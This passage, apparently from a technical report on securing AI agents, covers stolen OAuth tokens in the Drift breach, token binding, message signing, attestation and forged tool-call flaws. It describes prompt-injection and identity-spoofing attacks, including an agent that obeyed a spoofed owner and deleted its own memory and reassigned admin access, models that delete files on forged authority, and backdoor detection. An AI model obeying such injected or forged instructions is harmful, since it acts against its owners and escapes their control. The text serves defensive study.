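The model can still write a bad policy, and it cannot foresee actions that depend on text it hasn't seen, such as instructions in a manager's email. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 tasks of their own. The agent completed 12 on average, compared with 14 without any policy and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. An email planted in the inbox told the agent to forward security messages. The unrestricted agent did so even when the user had asked it only to sort emails, while the prototype refused in every task except one that called for carrying out instructions in urgent emails. These are early results from a simple agent, but they suggest that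 the design need not make an agent much less useful.

The shop's $100 refund ceiling and list of approved accounts belong in ordinary code, which can compare numbers and names without a model. A model could check for problems these rules miss, such as a complaint that contradicts the delivery record. If the model can only block refunds that the rules allow, a mistaken "allow" from it can't raise the ceiling.

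## Stolen agent tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

An attacker who steals an AI agent's credential can make calls that bypass the agent's policy checks. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens to copy records from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service where businesses keep sales contacts and support cases. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. With these tokens, the attackers could call Salesforce directly, without having to trick the chat model.

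Drift connected to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another service on a customer's behalf without the customer's password. After an administrator approves the connection once, a login service called the authorisation server issues an access token, which the program sends with every call. The server often also issues a refresh token, which the program can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

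### From a code repository to customers' records

Salesloft, the sales software company that owns Drift, hired the Google-owned security firm Mandiant to investigate. According to the findings in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code from it, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

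CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered the GitHub account. The route from GitHub to AWS is also unclear. Mandiant found that the attackers had searched for secrets on GitHub and copied some from environment variables, so they may have used one of these to enter the AWS systems.

Google's advisory on the attacks, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the use of the tokens on Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google believes the attackers mainly wanted more credentials, because they searched the stolen records for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The attack did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

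The network company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its breach. The attackers entered its Salesforce account late on 12 August. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how support staff handled cases and looked up the limits on data requests. On 17 August they exported the text of its support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the breach only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. It then reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Some customers had pasted credentials into their support cases. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in these cases and replaced them, but saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

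Salesloft at first told customers without a Salesforce connection that the breach did not affect them. On 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company, found that the breach had exposed one of its email accounts but had not touched its Salesforce records.

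The number of victims is less certain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News later reported that only 22 companies had confirmed an impact by early September. *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), published by Okta, which sells identity products, describes the 700 as compromised, a stronger claim than Google made. The true number is probably between 22 and 700, since some victims may not have announced that they were affected and some organisations on Google's list may have lost nothing.

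Google calls the attackers UNC6395 and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1. Two network addresses that Cloudflare recorded also appear in Google's advisory, so both companies were very probably tracking the same attackers. These labels only group similar activity and do not identify a person, gang or government.

### Why Salesforce could not tell the thief from the agent

Drift's access tokens worked as bearer tokens. A service that receives one can check that it is genuine, has not expired and permits the requested action, but a stolen token passes all three checks. Larsen and colleagues list four names that the attackers' programs used to identify themselves, two of which belong to widely used Python tools. Salesforce could not have relied on such names, because a program can use any name and a more careful thief could have copied Drift's.

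A policy engine on Drift's side could not have helped, because the calls went directly from the attackers' machines to Salesforce. The online shop has the same weakness if only its own hook enforces the $100 refund ceiling. A thief who copies the support agent's token can use a laptop to request a $60,000 refund directly from the payment provider. The provider pays because the token is valid and permits refunds. The shop's hook, policy engine and gateway all work correctly, but none of them receives the call.

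The agent's own logs show nothing unusual either. The shop can compare the provider's list of refunds with those its enforcement point released. Any refund that appears only on the provider's list bypassed the enforcement point. This detects the theft after the money has gone, but an hourly comparison could still stop the second refund.

The attackers did connect from different IP addresses than Drift, which Salesforce could see. Salesloft had declared the addresses Drift used, and some of the attackers' addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Okta also used Drift, but had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved addresses. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attackers tried a stolen Drift token on this account and failed because of that restriction. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that the company had seen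 a "short burst of attempts" from outside the permitted range.

Restricting the IP addresses from which a token can be used has the best evidence of any defence in this case, since Okta faced the same attack, from thieves with a valid token, and lost no data. But many companies don't do this, because many services don't offer the option, and where they do, staff have to get a list of addresses from every supplier and enter it by hand. The restriction also fails if the thief makes the calls from inside the supplier's systems, because those calls come from an approved address.

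### Tokens that work only with a key

A sender-constrained token is useless without a private key that belongs to the agent. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the standard also known as RFC 9449, describe one form, which works as follows:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests an access token, it includes a short statement signed with the private key. The authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key, for example by writing the key's fingerprint into the token.
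3. For each call, the agent signs a new statement, called a proof. It contains the address and method of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the signature and these details, and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token. If any check fails, it must refuse the call.

A thief who has only the token can't produce the proof. Copying an old proof is of little use, because it works for only one address and method, and services should accept it for no more than seconds or minutes. A service can also store the identifiers it has received and reject repeats. However, the proof does not cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the refund amount, so the shop still needs its check on the arguments.

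*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 8705) describes another form. The agent proves that it has the key by presenting a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection. The authorisation server ties the token to that certificate's hash, and the service checks that the token and certificate match. The agent doesn't have to sign each call, but the service must ask for the certificate before it has seen the token, so it has to know in advance which connections need one.

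Either form would have stopped the attackers from using Drift's tokens on their own machines, unless they had also copied the private keys. If Drift had kept the keys beside the tokens on AWS, one theft could have taken both. A hardware security module, a device that signs with a key but never releases it, would have prevented the copying. Okta presents DPoP as a way to stop the replay of stolen tokens, which is true only if the keys are stored this safely.

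Even a key that nobody can copy gives little protection while an attacker controls the agent's machine. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who runs code inside the agent's program can make it sign any proof and then use those proofs from elsewhere. The attacker can also sign proofs with future dates and save them for later. A service can prevent the use of future-dated proofs by sending the agent an unpredictable value that each new proof must contain. The attacker must then stay in the agent's system to keep using the token, which gives the operator more chances to notice the intrusion.

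### A one-hour token when detection takes ten days

Suppose a thief copies credentials from the shop's agent, and staff take ten days to notice and revoke them. The attacks on Salesforce also lasted about ten days.

| What the thief has | When it stops working | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A one-hour access token | When it expires | At most 1 hour |
| A refresh token that the thief can use | When staff revoke it | 10 × 24 = 240 hours |

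A thief with the refresh token can get new access tokens every hour, about 240 in all, so their one-hour lifetime provides almost no protection.

A thief may not be able to use a stolen refresh token by itself. If an agent has its own login credentials at the authorisation server, OAuth requires it to use them whenever it presents a refresh token. DPoP does not tie these refresh tokens to the agent's key because Fett and colleagues regard them as already protected. This is reasonable if the thief has only the refresh token, but much less reassuring after a break-in like the one at Drift, where the login credentials may have been in the same systems. Salesloft later replaced its centrally managed OAuth credentials, which invalidated all the affected tokens.

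An hour can also be long enough to do serious damage. A thief working at the speed of the Cloudflare export could run 17 exports of that size in an hour. But the attackers first spent more than four days exploring Cloudflare's records. With a one-hour token and no way to renew it, they would have had to work faster or go back to Drift's systems for another. They might have been able to get another, because Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September.

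An authorisation server can shorten the ten days by replacing the refresh token each time someone uses it. If the thief uses the shop's refresh token first, the agent will later present an invalid copy. The server can take this as a sign of theft and cancel the connection. If the agent renews its access every hour, the invalid copy reaches the server within about an hour of the thief's first renewal. This method doesn't work if the agent has stopped running, because then only the thief presents the token.

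### Why a revoked token can still work

Campbell and colleagues describe two ways a service can check a token. It can ask the authorisation server whether the token is still valid. It can also check the token locally if the token is self-contained, meaning that it is signed and lists its own permissions and expiry time.

A local check is quick and still works if the authorisation server is down, but it does not detect a revocation. For example, the authorisation server might issue the shop's agent a token at noon that expires at one o'clock. Staff discover a theft and revoke the token at 12.10. The token's signature is still correct and it has not expired, so the payment provider accepts it for another 50 minutes. If the token had been valid for a day, the thief could have used it for almost 24 hours after the revocation.

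Checking every call with the authorisation server closes this gap but slows each call. An outage of that server also forces a choice between refusing calls and letting them through, just as an outage of the policy engine does. The shop's suppliers could reasonably check every refund with the server and check order lookups locally, using tokens that last a few minutes.

Revocation also has to cover every kind of credential. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth connections it managed, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the relevant service.

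### Less access in each token

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, but the thief could use the stolen token to export the text of Cloudflare's support cases. A token that could only create cases would have prevented this export, although a thief could still have created false ones. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application only the access it needs.

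Scopes are often too broad to solve the problem alone. The shop's agent has to read orders to answer questions about them, and a scope for reading orders usually covers every customer's orders. A limit on volume would help, because a chat agent looks up a few orders at a time and does not need to export thousands in three minutes.

OAuth's standard for token exchange, RFC 8693, can be used to limit an agent to one user's records. The agent sends the authorisation server the user's token and its own, and receives a new token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. The service can then enforce the limit and log both names. If one agent passes the task to another, the token can also record the earlier agents, but under the standard services should not use those entries to decide access. Enforcing Tallam's rule, under which the last agent has only the permissions that everyone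 in the chain shares, would therefore require additional checks.

In the Drift breach, token exchange could have limited each stolen token to one user's records. A thief could still have used the tokens, because an exchanged token is an ordinary bearer token unless the server also ties it to a key. Token exchange also suits Drift poorly, because most visitors to a company's website have no account in its Salesforce system and so no permissions to pass on.

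### Identities issued at run time

The attackers could take secrets from GitHub because Salesloft had stored them there. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs, makes many such secrets unnecessary. When a program starts, a service on the same machine checks attributes such as its container and account, then issues it a short-lived certificate or signed token and renews it automatically. The certificate can also supply the key for a certificate-bound access token.

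If the attackers reached Drift's AWS systems with a stored secret, SPIFFE could have stopped them there. But they had also set up workflows on GitHub. If Salesloft's rules had given an identity to every workflow in a repository, the attackers' workflows would have received them too. SPIFFE also could not have replaced Drift's tokens for Salesforce unless Salesforce accepted SPIFFE identities, either directly or in exchange for its own tokens.

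Operators can also keep tokens in a separate service where the agent cannot read them, as LiteLLM does with model providers' keys. At Drift, the attackers got into the cloud systems that held the tokens, so a separate store would have stopped them only if the credentials they had stolen did not also give access to it. During the clean-up, Salesloft and Mandiant isolated Drift's connection points to other services and stopped using personal access tokens on GitHub.

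### Which services and protocols accept constrained tokens

A sender-constrained token protects the agent only at services that check the key. Fett and colleagues expect services that don't support DPoP to accept such a token as an ordinary bearer token. This lets companies introduce DPoP gradually, but a thief can use a stolen token at those services without a proof. Services that support both DPoP and bearer tokens must refuse a sender-constrained token that arrives without its proof.

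The authorisation server may also issue an ordinary bearer token in response to a DPoP request. The response includes the token type, and an agent that depends on DPoP's protection must discard a bearer token. A developer who overlooks this check could wrongly believe for months that a thief couldn't use the agent's tokens.

The November 2025 edition of MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, included only part of this protection. Where a tool server uses the protocol's OAuth rules, agents send it ordinary bearer tokens. Each server must accept only tokens issued for it, which prevents a malicious tool server from using an agent's token elsewhere. This rule would not have helped Drift's customers, because the attackers used the tokens at the service they were issued for.

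Attackers soon repeated the method. According to Okta, from late October 2025 they stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce, and used them on Gainsight customers' accounts. Okta says more than 200 organisations had their tokens exposed. Okta was itself a Gainsight customer and again lost no data, which it attributes to the same controls, including its limits on where a token can be used.

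## Forged identities: message signing in aiAuthZ and software attestation

The thieves in the Drift breach had genuine tokens. An attacker without a token can try to forge an identity. A request from an agent depends on three claims that could be false.

Suppose the online shop's staff also give instructions to the support agent in a chat program, and the manager is allowed to order refunds of up to $500. When the agent requests a $400 refund, the shop assumes that the manager asked for it, that the support agent is the program making the call, and that the agent still runs the model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) that the shop approved. Proving one assumption does not prove the others. A temporary worker can write to the genuine agent under the manager's name, another program can pose as the agent, and someone can rewrite the genuine agent's system prompt without touching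 its credentials.

Forging a user's identity can be as easy as changing a name. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent checked the account's permanent user ID and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it had no record of that exchange and accepted the name. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), it then deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then asked the owner to confirm their identity through a Discord account that might itself have been compromised.

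### Asking the model to judge a claim of authority

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested how models acting as file-management agents responded to a memory record containing a false claim of authority to order a deletion. The system prompt did not forbid deleting files.

The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected the false claim in 98.7% of 150 trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. Leong withdrew this interpretation in October. The 98.7% figure came from a keyword search, which also counted replies that found no sign of a fabricated claim. When Leong repeated the test and kept the full replies, the model deleted the files in all 150 trials, but the two judge models never agreed that it had called the claim false.

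In a separate test, Leong ran 3,000 trials on ten models, instructing them to examine the record before acting. The models deleted files in 509 trials, and both judges found that 25 of those replies (5%) also expressed doubt about the claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 18 of the 25, and a third judge read those as stating that the record was forged. The other seven came from GPT-4.1-nano, which stated only that it could not verify the record. A model can therefore call an authority forged and obey it anyway, but this was rare. The evidence is thin because the 25 replies contain only 12 different texts and no person checked the judges' readings.

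A stronger reason not to rely on the model is that its behaviour can depend heavily on the instruction. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 6 of 150 trials with one version of the instruction and in all 150 with another. A model's doubt also did not reliably indicate forgery, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials.

A model receives only text, and anyone who can write to its memory can insert a claim of authority, so software outside the model has to check identity. Leong built such a check, and it rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, as its design guaranteed. It could not judge the requests in correctly signed records, so the confused deputy problem remained. When such a record contained an unwanted request and the agent had permission to delete files in one folder, the agent deleted files there in 31 of 42 trials.

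### How aiAuthZ connects a tool call to a person

Kodathala (2026), in *AIAUTHZ*, describes an open-source gateway, published in July 2026, that checks the sender of every message. Each user receives a secret key at registration, and the gateway keeps a copy. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The user's program signs the message. It uses the key to calculate a code from the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a hash of the message, the time and a nonce, which is a random number for one use only. The method is called HMAC-SHA256. Anyone who changes one of these items needs the key to calculate a new code.
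2. The gateway checks that the time is within 300 seconds of its own clock, recalculates the code, and confirms that it has not seen the nonce before.
3. The first verified message ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. It also gives each verified message an identifier that is valid for a limited time. The agent must include the latest one with every tool call.
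4. The gateway checks the call against the policy: whether this user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are permitted, and whether the tool has reached its rate limit. The policy is on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials, so a misled agent cannot rewrite it.
5. The gateway adds every decision to an audit log. It also issues a receipt for each message it accepts.

If the temporary worker writes under the manager's display name, the worker's key still produces the code, so the gateway applies the worker's permissions regardless of the message's text. In a group chat, the shop would need a separate session for each member of staff.

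### A replayed refund message

Suppose the manager signs a request for a $60 refund at 10.00, and a fraudster obtains a copy of the message, including its code. The fraudster cannot sign a new request without the key, but can send this one again to try to get a second refund.

| Time received | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | The manager's original | Accepted |
| 10.02 | An exact copy | Rejected, because the gateway has seen the nonce |
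| 10.02 | A copy with a new nonce | Rejected, because the code no longer matches |
| 10.06 | An exact copy | Rejected, because it is 360 seconds old |
| 10.06 | A copy with a new time | Rejected, because the code no longer matches |

The time limit lets the gateway delete nonces, but only after their messages have expired. If the gateway accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds ahead of or behind its own clock, a message marked with time t is valid from t − 300 to t + 300, so the gateway must store its nonce for 600 seconds. For example, if the manager's clock is five minutes fast, a message sent at 10.00 is marked 10.05 and stays valid until 10.10. A gateway that deleted nonces after 300 seconds would accept a copy at 10.06.

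Fast clocks also caused a fault in Leong's checker. It accepted a record dated 600 seconds in the future because the record's negative age was below the maximum. The fix, as with ScopeGate's amount check, is to require the value to fall within a range.

Replay protection also depends on where the gateway stores the nonces. If the shop runs three copies of the gateway and each keeps its own list, the fraudster can send the $60 request to the two that have not received it. Kodathala therefore requires all copies to share one list. A restart can erase a list kept only in memory. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a checker for coding agents that writes each nonce to disk before accepting the request, and refuses any request signed before the checker last started.

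### The audit chain and the receipt

aiAuthZ's audit log makes later changes visible by linking each record to the one before it. For record n with contents rₙ, the gateway stores the hash

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ).

Suppose someone changes record 40 of a 100-record log from "deny" to "allow". Its hash no longer matches its contents. If they recalculate that hash, record 41 no longer matches it, so they have to recalculate every hash up to record 100. An attacker with full access to the database can do that quickly, because the calculation needs no secret. The operator should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite, since a rewritten chain would not reproduce the saved hash.

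The copied hash also protects the end of the log. Without it, an attacker could delete records 91 to 100 unnoticed, because the remaining 90 still form a valid chain. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a similar log and found that they could detect edits but not deletions from the end.

The hashes in aiAuthZ cover a digest of each message rather than the stored text, so the shop can erase a customer's data when the law requires it and still verify the chain.

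The receipt is a QR code containing the user's and message's identifiers and a verification code calculated with a secret key. Kodathala chose this format because people forward receipts as screenshots and compressed images, which break an ordinary signature on the file. In tests with 25 receipts in each of eight conditions, 94% verified on average, and none of 25 receipts made with a wrong key did. Two of the 25 undamaged images failed to verify, so a failure does not prove forgery.

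The receipt has limited value as evidence. It shows that the gateway accepted a message from the manager, but not which tool calls followed. The gateway also has the key, so it could have made the receipt itself. If the manager denies ordering a $400 refund, the receipt will not convince anyone who distrusts the shop. A public-key signature would be better evidence, but Kodathala chose the shared key because it is faster.

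### Results with 15 models

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, running each attack five times per model. One model completed only four of the attacks, which left 116 pairs of model and attack. In 44 of these pairs, the model made a dangerous call in at least one of the five runs. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. A content filter marked only four of the eight attacks as unsafe, because the requests look ordinary and differ from legitimate ones only in who sends them.

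With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached its tool. Any working policy engine would have blocked the calls, because the experiment set the caller's role in advance and every attack needed a tool that role could not use.

A second experiment tested the value of checking identity. The full design blocked all nine cases, which came from the same study, while a version with rules on arguments but no check on the user blocked four. The five it missed involved tools that the owner may use but the attacker may not. Without knowing who is asking, a policy can only allow such a tool to both or forbid it to both. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of competing designs for this comparison, so the results show what identity checks add but do not rank real products.

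A third experiment used banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Identity checks made no difference because the planted text reached the agent while it was working for its genuine user. A list of approved payees blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, although the injections had not succeeded against these two models even without the gateway. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 100% to 80%.

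The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, not counting the call's network trip to a separate host, which would usually take much longer.

All these results apply only to calls that go through the gateway. When Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent programs but left their built-in tools switched on, the models used those tools and never called the gateway. aiAuthZ includes a program that checks the agent's configuration for this mistake. The operator can also put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, or keep the tools' credentials in the gateway so that the built-in tools can't use them.

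### Stolen user keys and compromised clients

A thief who copies the manager's key can sign new messages with a current time and a fresh nonce, and every identity check will succeed. Until the shop replaces the key, only the manager's own limits, such as the $500 ceiling and the rate limits, still apply. The gateway needs a copy of every user's key to check the codes, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can pose as any user.

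The shop's customers would not have their own keys, so its website would have to sign their messages after they log in. A thief with a customer's password would then get valid signatures too.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes keeping signing keys in a separate store that only registered programs can reach. This makes a key harder to steal. As with sender-constrained tokens, however, malicious software on the manager's computer might still get a registered program to sign a message the manager never wrote.

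A compromised client can also show the user one action and request another. *Approve What, Exactly?* cites released agent products in which the call that ran was not the one the user had approved. If the manager's program displays a $40 refund but signs a request for $400, the gateway receives a correctly signed request. To prevent this, the manager would have to read the amount on a device the compromised program does not control.

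A prompt-injected agent can do harm without a key or a compromised client, because the signature covers the user's message and not the tool calls that follow. Suppose the manager signs a question about a late parcel, and the agent then reads an email telling it to refund $400. The agent can attach the identifier of the manager's message to the refund call. The manager is authorised to order such refunds, so the gateway allows the call unless a rule on the destination or the order stops it. The keystore design also fixes the user's original words at the start of the session so that the agent cannot change them later. A separate check is still needed to decide whether a refund is a reasonable response to a question about a parcel.

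### Checking the agent and its software

ATI, a design for agents that work across organisations, deals with the other two claims, the agent's identity and the software behind it. Each agent has a pair of keys, and its identifier is the hash of its public key, so another program cannot use the identifier without the matching private key. A certificate from the agent's organisation links the identifier to that organisation. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, requiring a key raised the block rate for an outsider without credentials from 20% to 100%.

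They also found that their test system stored each certificate's expiry date outside the signed part, so someone able to edit a certificate could extend its validity. Signing the date with the rest of the certificate fixes this.

None of these checks detects a change to the software behind the key, because the key and certificate stay the same. Attestation checks what an agent is running. Just before the agent's model starts work, ATI compares the model, a web-search tool's module and function names, and a hash of the system prompt with their approved values. Any difference leads to a refusal.

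Nguyen and Husain ran each attack in 75 trials (five models, five wordings and three repetitions) and dropped a few that failed for technical reasons. Five models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

| Change behind the agent's name | Stopped before attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted model | 0% | 100% |
| Altered tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

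The first column depends on how the models behaved. They often refused to follow a poisoned search tool, but refused a tampered system prompt less often. The figure for a substituted model is 0% because the replacement, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the agent's normal work. It had nothing harmful to refuse, so without a comparison every trial counted as a success for the attacker.

### Why an altered prompt always fails the comparison

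The 100% for an altered prompt was predictable. Let p be the approved prompt and H(p) its recorded hash. The experimenters replaced p with a different prompt p′. Two different texts practically never have the same SHA-256 hash, so

H(p′) ≠ H(p),

and the program refuses the request. The number of trials and the choice of model make no difference. The test confirms that the program makes the comparison before the model runs, but it does not measure how hard the check is to evade.

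A real attacker would look for a change that the comparison does not cover. ATI identifies the tool only by its module and function names, so someone could rewrite the code inside the approved function and still pass the comparison. A hash of the tool's code would detect the rewrite, but not a change in a library or web service the tool relies on.

The comparison also depends on a truthful report of what is running. In the tests, the check ran in the same process as the agent. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate package in which the agent's host sends a signed report to the other organisation, but the results do not come from it. An attacker who controls the host can run an altered prompt and report the hash of the approved one. Attestation by hardware that the host cannot control would make this harder, but ATI does not include it yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces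 TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes a specification for such evidence, which different cloud providers and their customers could use.

Another gap is that ATI's test system checks an agent only once, when a request first enters the federation, and does not check the agents that the request reaches later. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that MITRE, the organisation behind the catalogue of software flaws, considers a check at start-up insufficient because a program that passes can load unauthorised code afterwards.

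### Models that run on someone else's servers

Many companies rent their models, so they can't hash them. The model name that the provider returns is weak evidence of which model is running. Leong sent requests for GPT-4.1 with the same system prompt and type of attack, and the replies carried two server fingerprints. The model deleted files in 1 of 126 trials under one fingerprint and in 16 of 74 under the other. A check for the exact name "GPT-4.1" would have missed this difference.

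Operators can compare behaviour instead. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) builds a reference from how a known model carries out coding tasks and compares the rented service with it. The result is evidence for or against the provider's claim, but it doesn't prove which model is running.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) compares the text of replies. When the same model answered the same prompts again, similarity ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, where 1 means identical. Models with a hidden backdoor averaged 0.057 when compared with their originals, below the detection threshold of 0.146. Kimi K2.5 scored only just above the threshold, so a small change to the genuine service could trigger a false alarm. The backdoor tests used small open models, and an attacker who knows about the comparison might train a backdoor that changes ordinary replies less.

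### Legitimate updates and approved faults

A hash comparison detects every change to the system prompt, including harmless ones. If the shop corrects a spelling mistake, the hash changes, and partners will refuse the agent until the shop updates the approved value. In ATI's released package, the organisation's certificate authority writes that value into the agent's identity token, so even this correction needs a new token. ATI's six ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without (92% against 91%), but they covered everyday requests, not updates. Staff who see frequent false alarms could start approving new hashes without reading the changes, and could then approve an attacker's change too.

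The comparison also misses any fault that was present at approval. If the shop's approved prompt tells the agent to trust display names, it will match every time. The malicious LiteLLM releases would also have matched if staff had approved their hashes before anyone discovered the theft code. Attestation also does not detect when an approved agent reads a hostile email, because the agent's model, tools and system prompt are unchanged. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, the agents resisted prompt injection in 51% of trials without any of ATI's defences and in 52% with all of them.

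## Tool calls the model never made: flaws in AWS, Google and Vercel software

An attacker can also forge the model's decision to call a tool without altering the agent's identity or software. On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi of the company Stealth presented CoreBreak, a set of such flaws in software from AWS, Google and Vercel. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in several of the attacks the model never ran. The software received data that looked like a model's tool call and acted on it without checking that it came from a model.

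### How software recognises a tool call

*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) explains how a model's text becomes a tool call. The server combines the system prompt, the conversation and a list of tools into one long prompt. If the model's reply contains text in the agreed format for a call, the software around the model checks the arguments, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation for the next turn.

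At the online shop, a conversation about a broken lamp would then contain the customer's complaint, the model's proposal to refund $60 and the payment provider's confirmation. The SDK sends this message history to the model at every turn, because the model doesn't retain earlier turns. Some SDKs also use the history to determine the next step. If it contains a refund that the model has proposed but that hasn't run yet, these SDKs run it.

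The format of a tool call doesn't show who wrote it. Ronacher found that recent Claude models sometimes add invented fields when they call the editing tool of a coding agent named Pi, which rejects those calls and prompts the model to try again. A format check can therefore reject genuine calls, and it can also accept carefully forged ones. Software that has to verify where a call came from needs other evidence.

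### What went wrong at each vendor

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs agents for other companies. It includes a harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools. According to AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), an authenticated user could include a tool call in the conversation they submitted, and the harness could run the tool even though the model had not called it. The flaw affected the service until 31 July. AWS now rejects such calls on its servers before they reach the harness, and customers did not have to install anything.

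The attacker needed a login, but CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) rates the required privileges as low. If the shop had let its temporary worker ask the support agent about orders through AgentCore, the worker might have been able to run the refund tool and choose the amount.

The documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, describes a feature that pauses a tool until a person or a supervising system approves the call. The shop could use it to have a manager approve every refund. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), ADK did not check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool required approval, or that the approval matched the original call. An attacker who could add events to the session's history could therefore forge an approval, for instance for a $6,000 refund when the model had proposed $60.

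Google's patch added the three checks. They still depend on a genuine record of the original call, so someone who can rewrite the stored session could forge both the call and its approval.

A second flaw in ADK affected its resumable mode, which continues a session after an interruption. There, it accepted tool calls in messages written by the user. Google fixed both flaws in version 2.5.0, released on 16 July, but issued a CVE number only for the forged approvals because, according to Ingber and Ivgi, resumable mode is off by default. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) marks every version before 2.5.0 as affected by the approval flaw, although ADK's documentation lists the approval feature for Python only from version 1.14.0. Upgrading is sensible in any case because of the resumable-mode flaw.

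Vercel's packages connect its AI SDK to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agents work inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine, and a relay lets them use selected tools outside it. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* explains that the relay trusted any process whose command line contained the file path of an approved helper program. That path is as easy to copy as the program names that the attackers' tools used in the Drift breach, and its presence did not show that the model had requested anything.

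The attacker had to have code running in the sandbox already. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-64651* gives the example of a malicious dependency (a library the project relies on). Exploiting the flaw also required Linux and an active session with at least one outside tool. The repaired relay accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, single-use authorisation for the exact tool and input in the model's own call.

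| Product | What the attacker needed | Severity (out of 10) | Repair in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore harness | A valid login | 8.6 | On AWS's servers, by 31 July |
| Google ADK, tool approval | A way to add events to the session history | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
| Google ADK, resumable mode | A way to submit tool calls as a user | No separate entry | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
| Vercel's Codex package | Code running in the sandbox | 6.3 | Version 1.0.29, 10 July |
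| Vercel's OpenCode package | Code running in the sandbox | 6.3 | Version 1.0.28, 10 July |

The scores use version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Google calculated the 9.3 itself, assuming that the attacker needs no privileges. That assumption fits an application that lets strangers write to its session history, but the score overstates the danger for one that doesn't.

NVD's description of the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package by mistake, so the versions in the table are a better guide for operators of Vercel's packages. The public records do not show whether anyone exploited these flaws before the vendors fixed them. Ingber and Ivgi sent their demonstration code to the vendors and have not published it.

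### Which defences the attacks skipped

If the shop had written its $100 limit only in the support agent's system prompt, a forged call for $60,000 could have gone straight to the refund tool, because a system prompt works only if a model reads it. Content filters on the model's input and output wouldn't have stopped the call either, nor would the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, the flagship models' own judgement prevented most of the forbidden actions, but it offers no protection against an attacker who can bypass the model.

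A policy check at dispatch, when the software passes the call to the tool, can still stop the refund, because $60,000 is over the limit no matter who proposed it. AWS describes a hook for this purpose and notes that model-level guardrails leave this gap. The hook must also run on any path that skips the model, and developers should test that it does.

Permissions at the tool add another barrier. If the payment provider limits the support agent's credential to $100 per refund, it will refuse the forged call even if the shop's own software has let it through.

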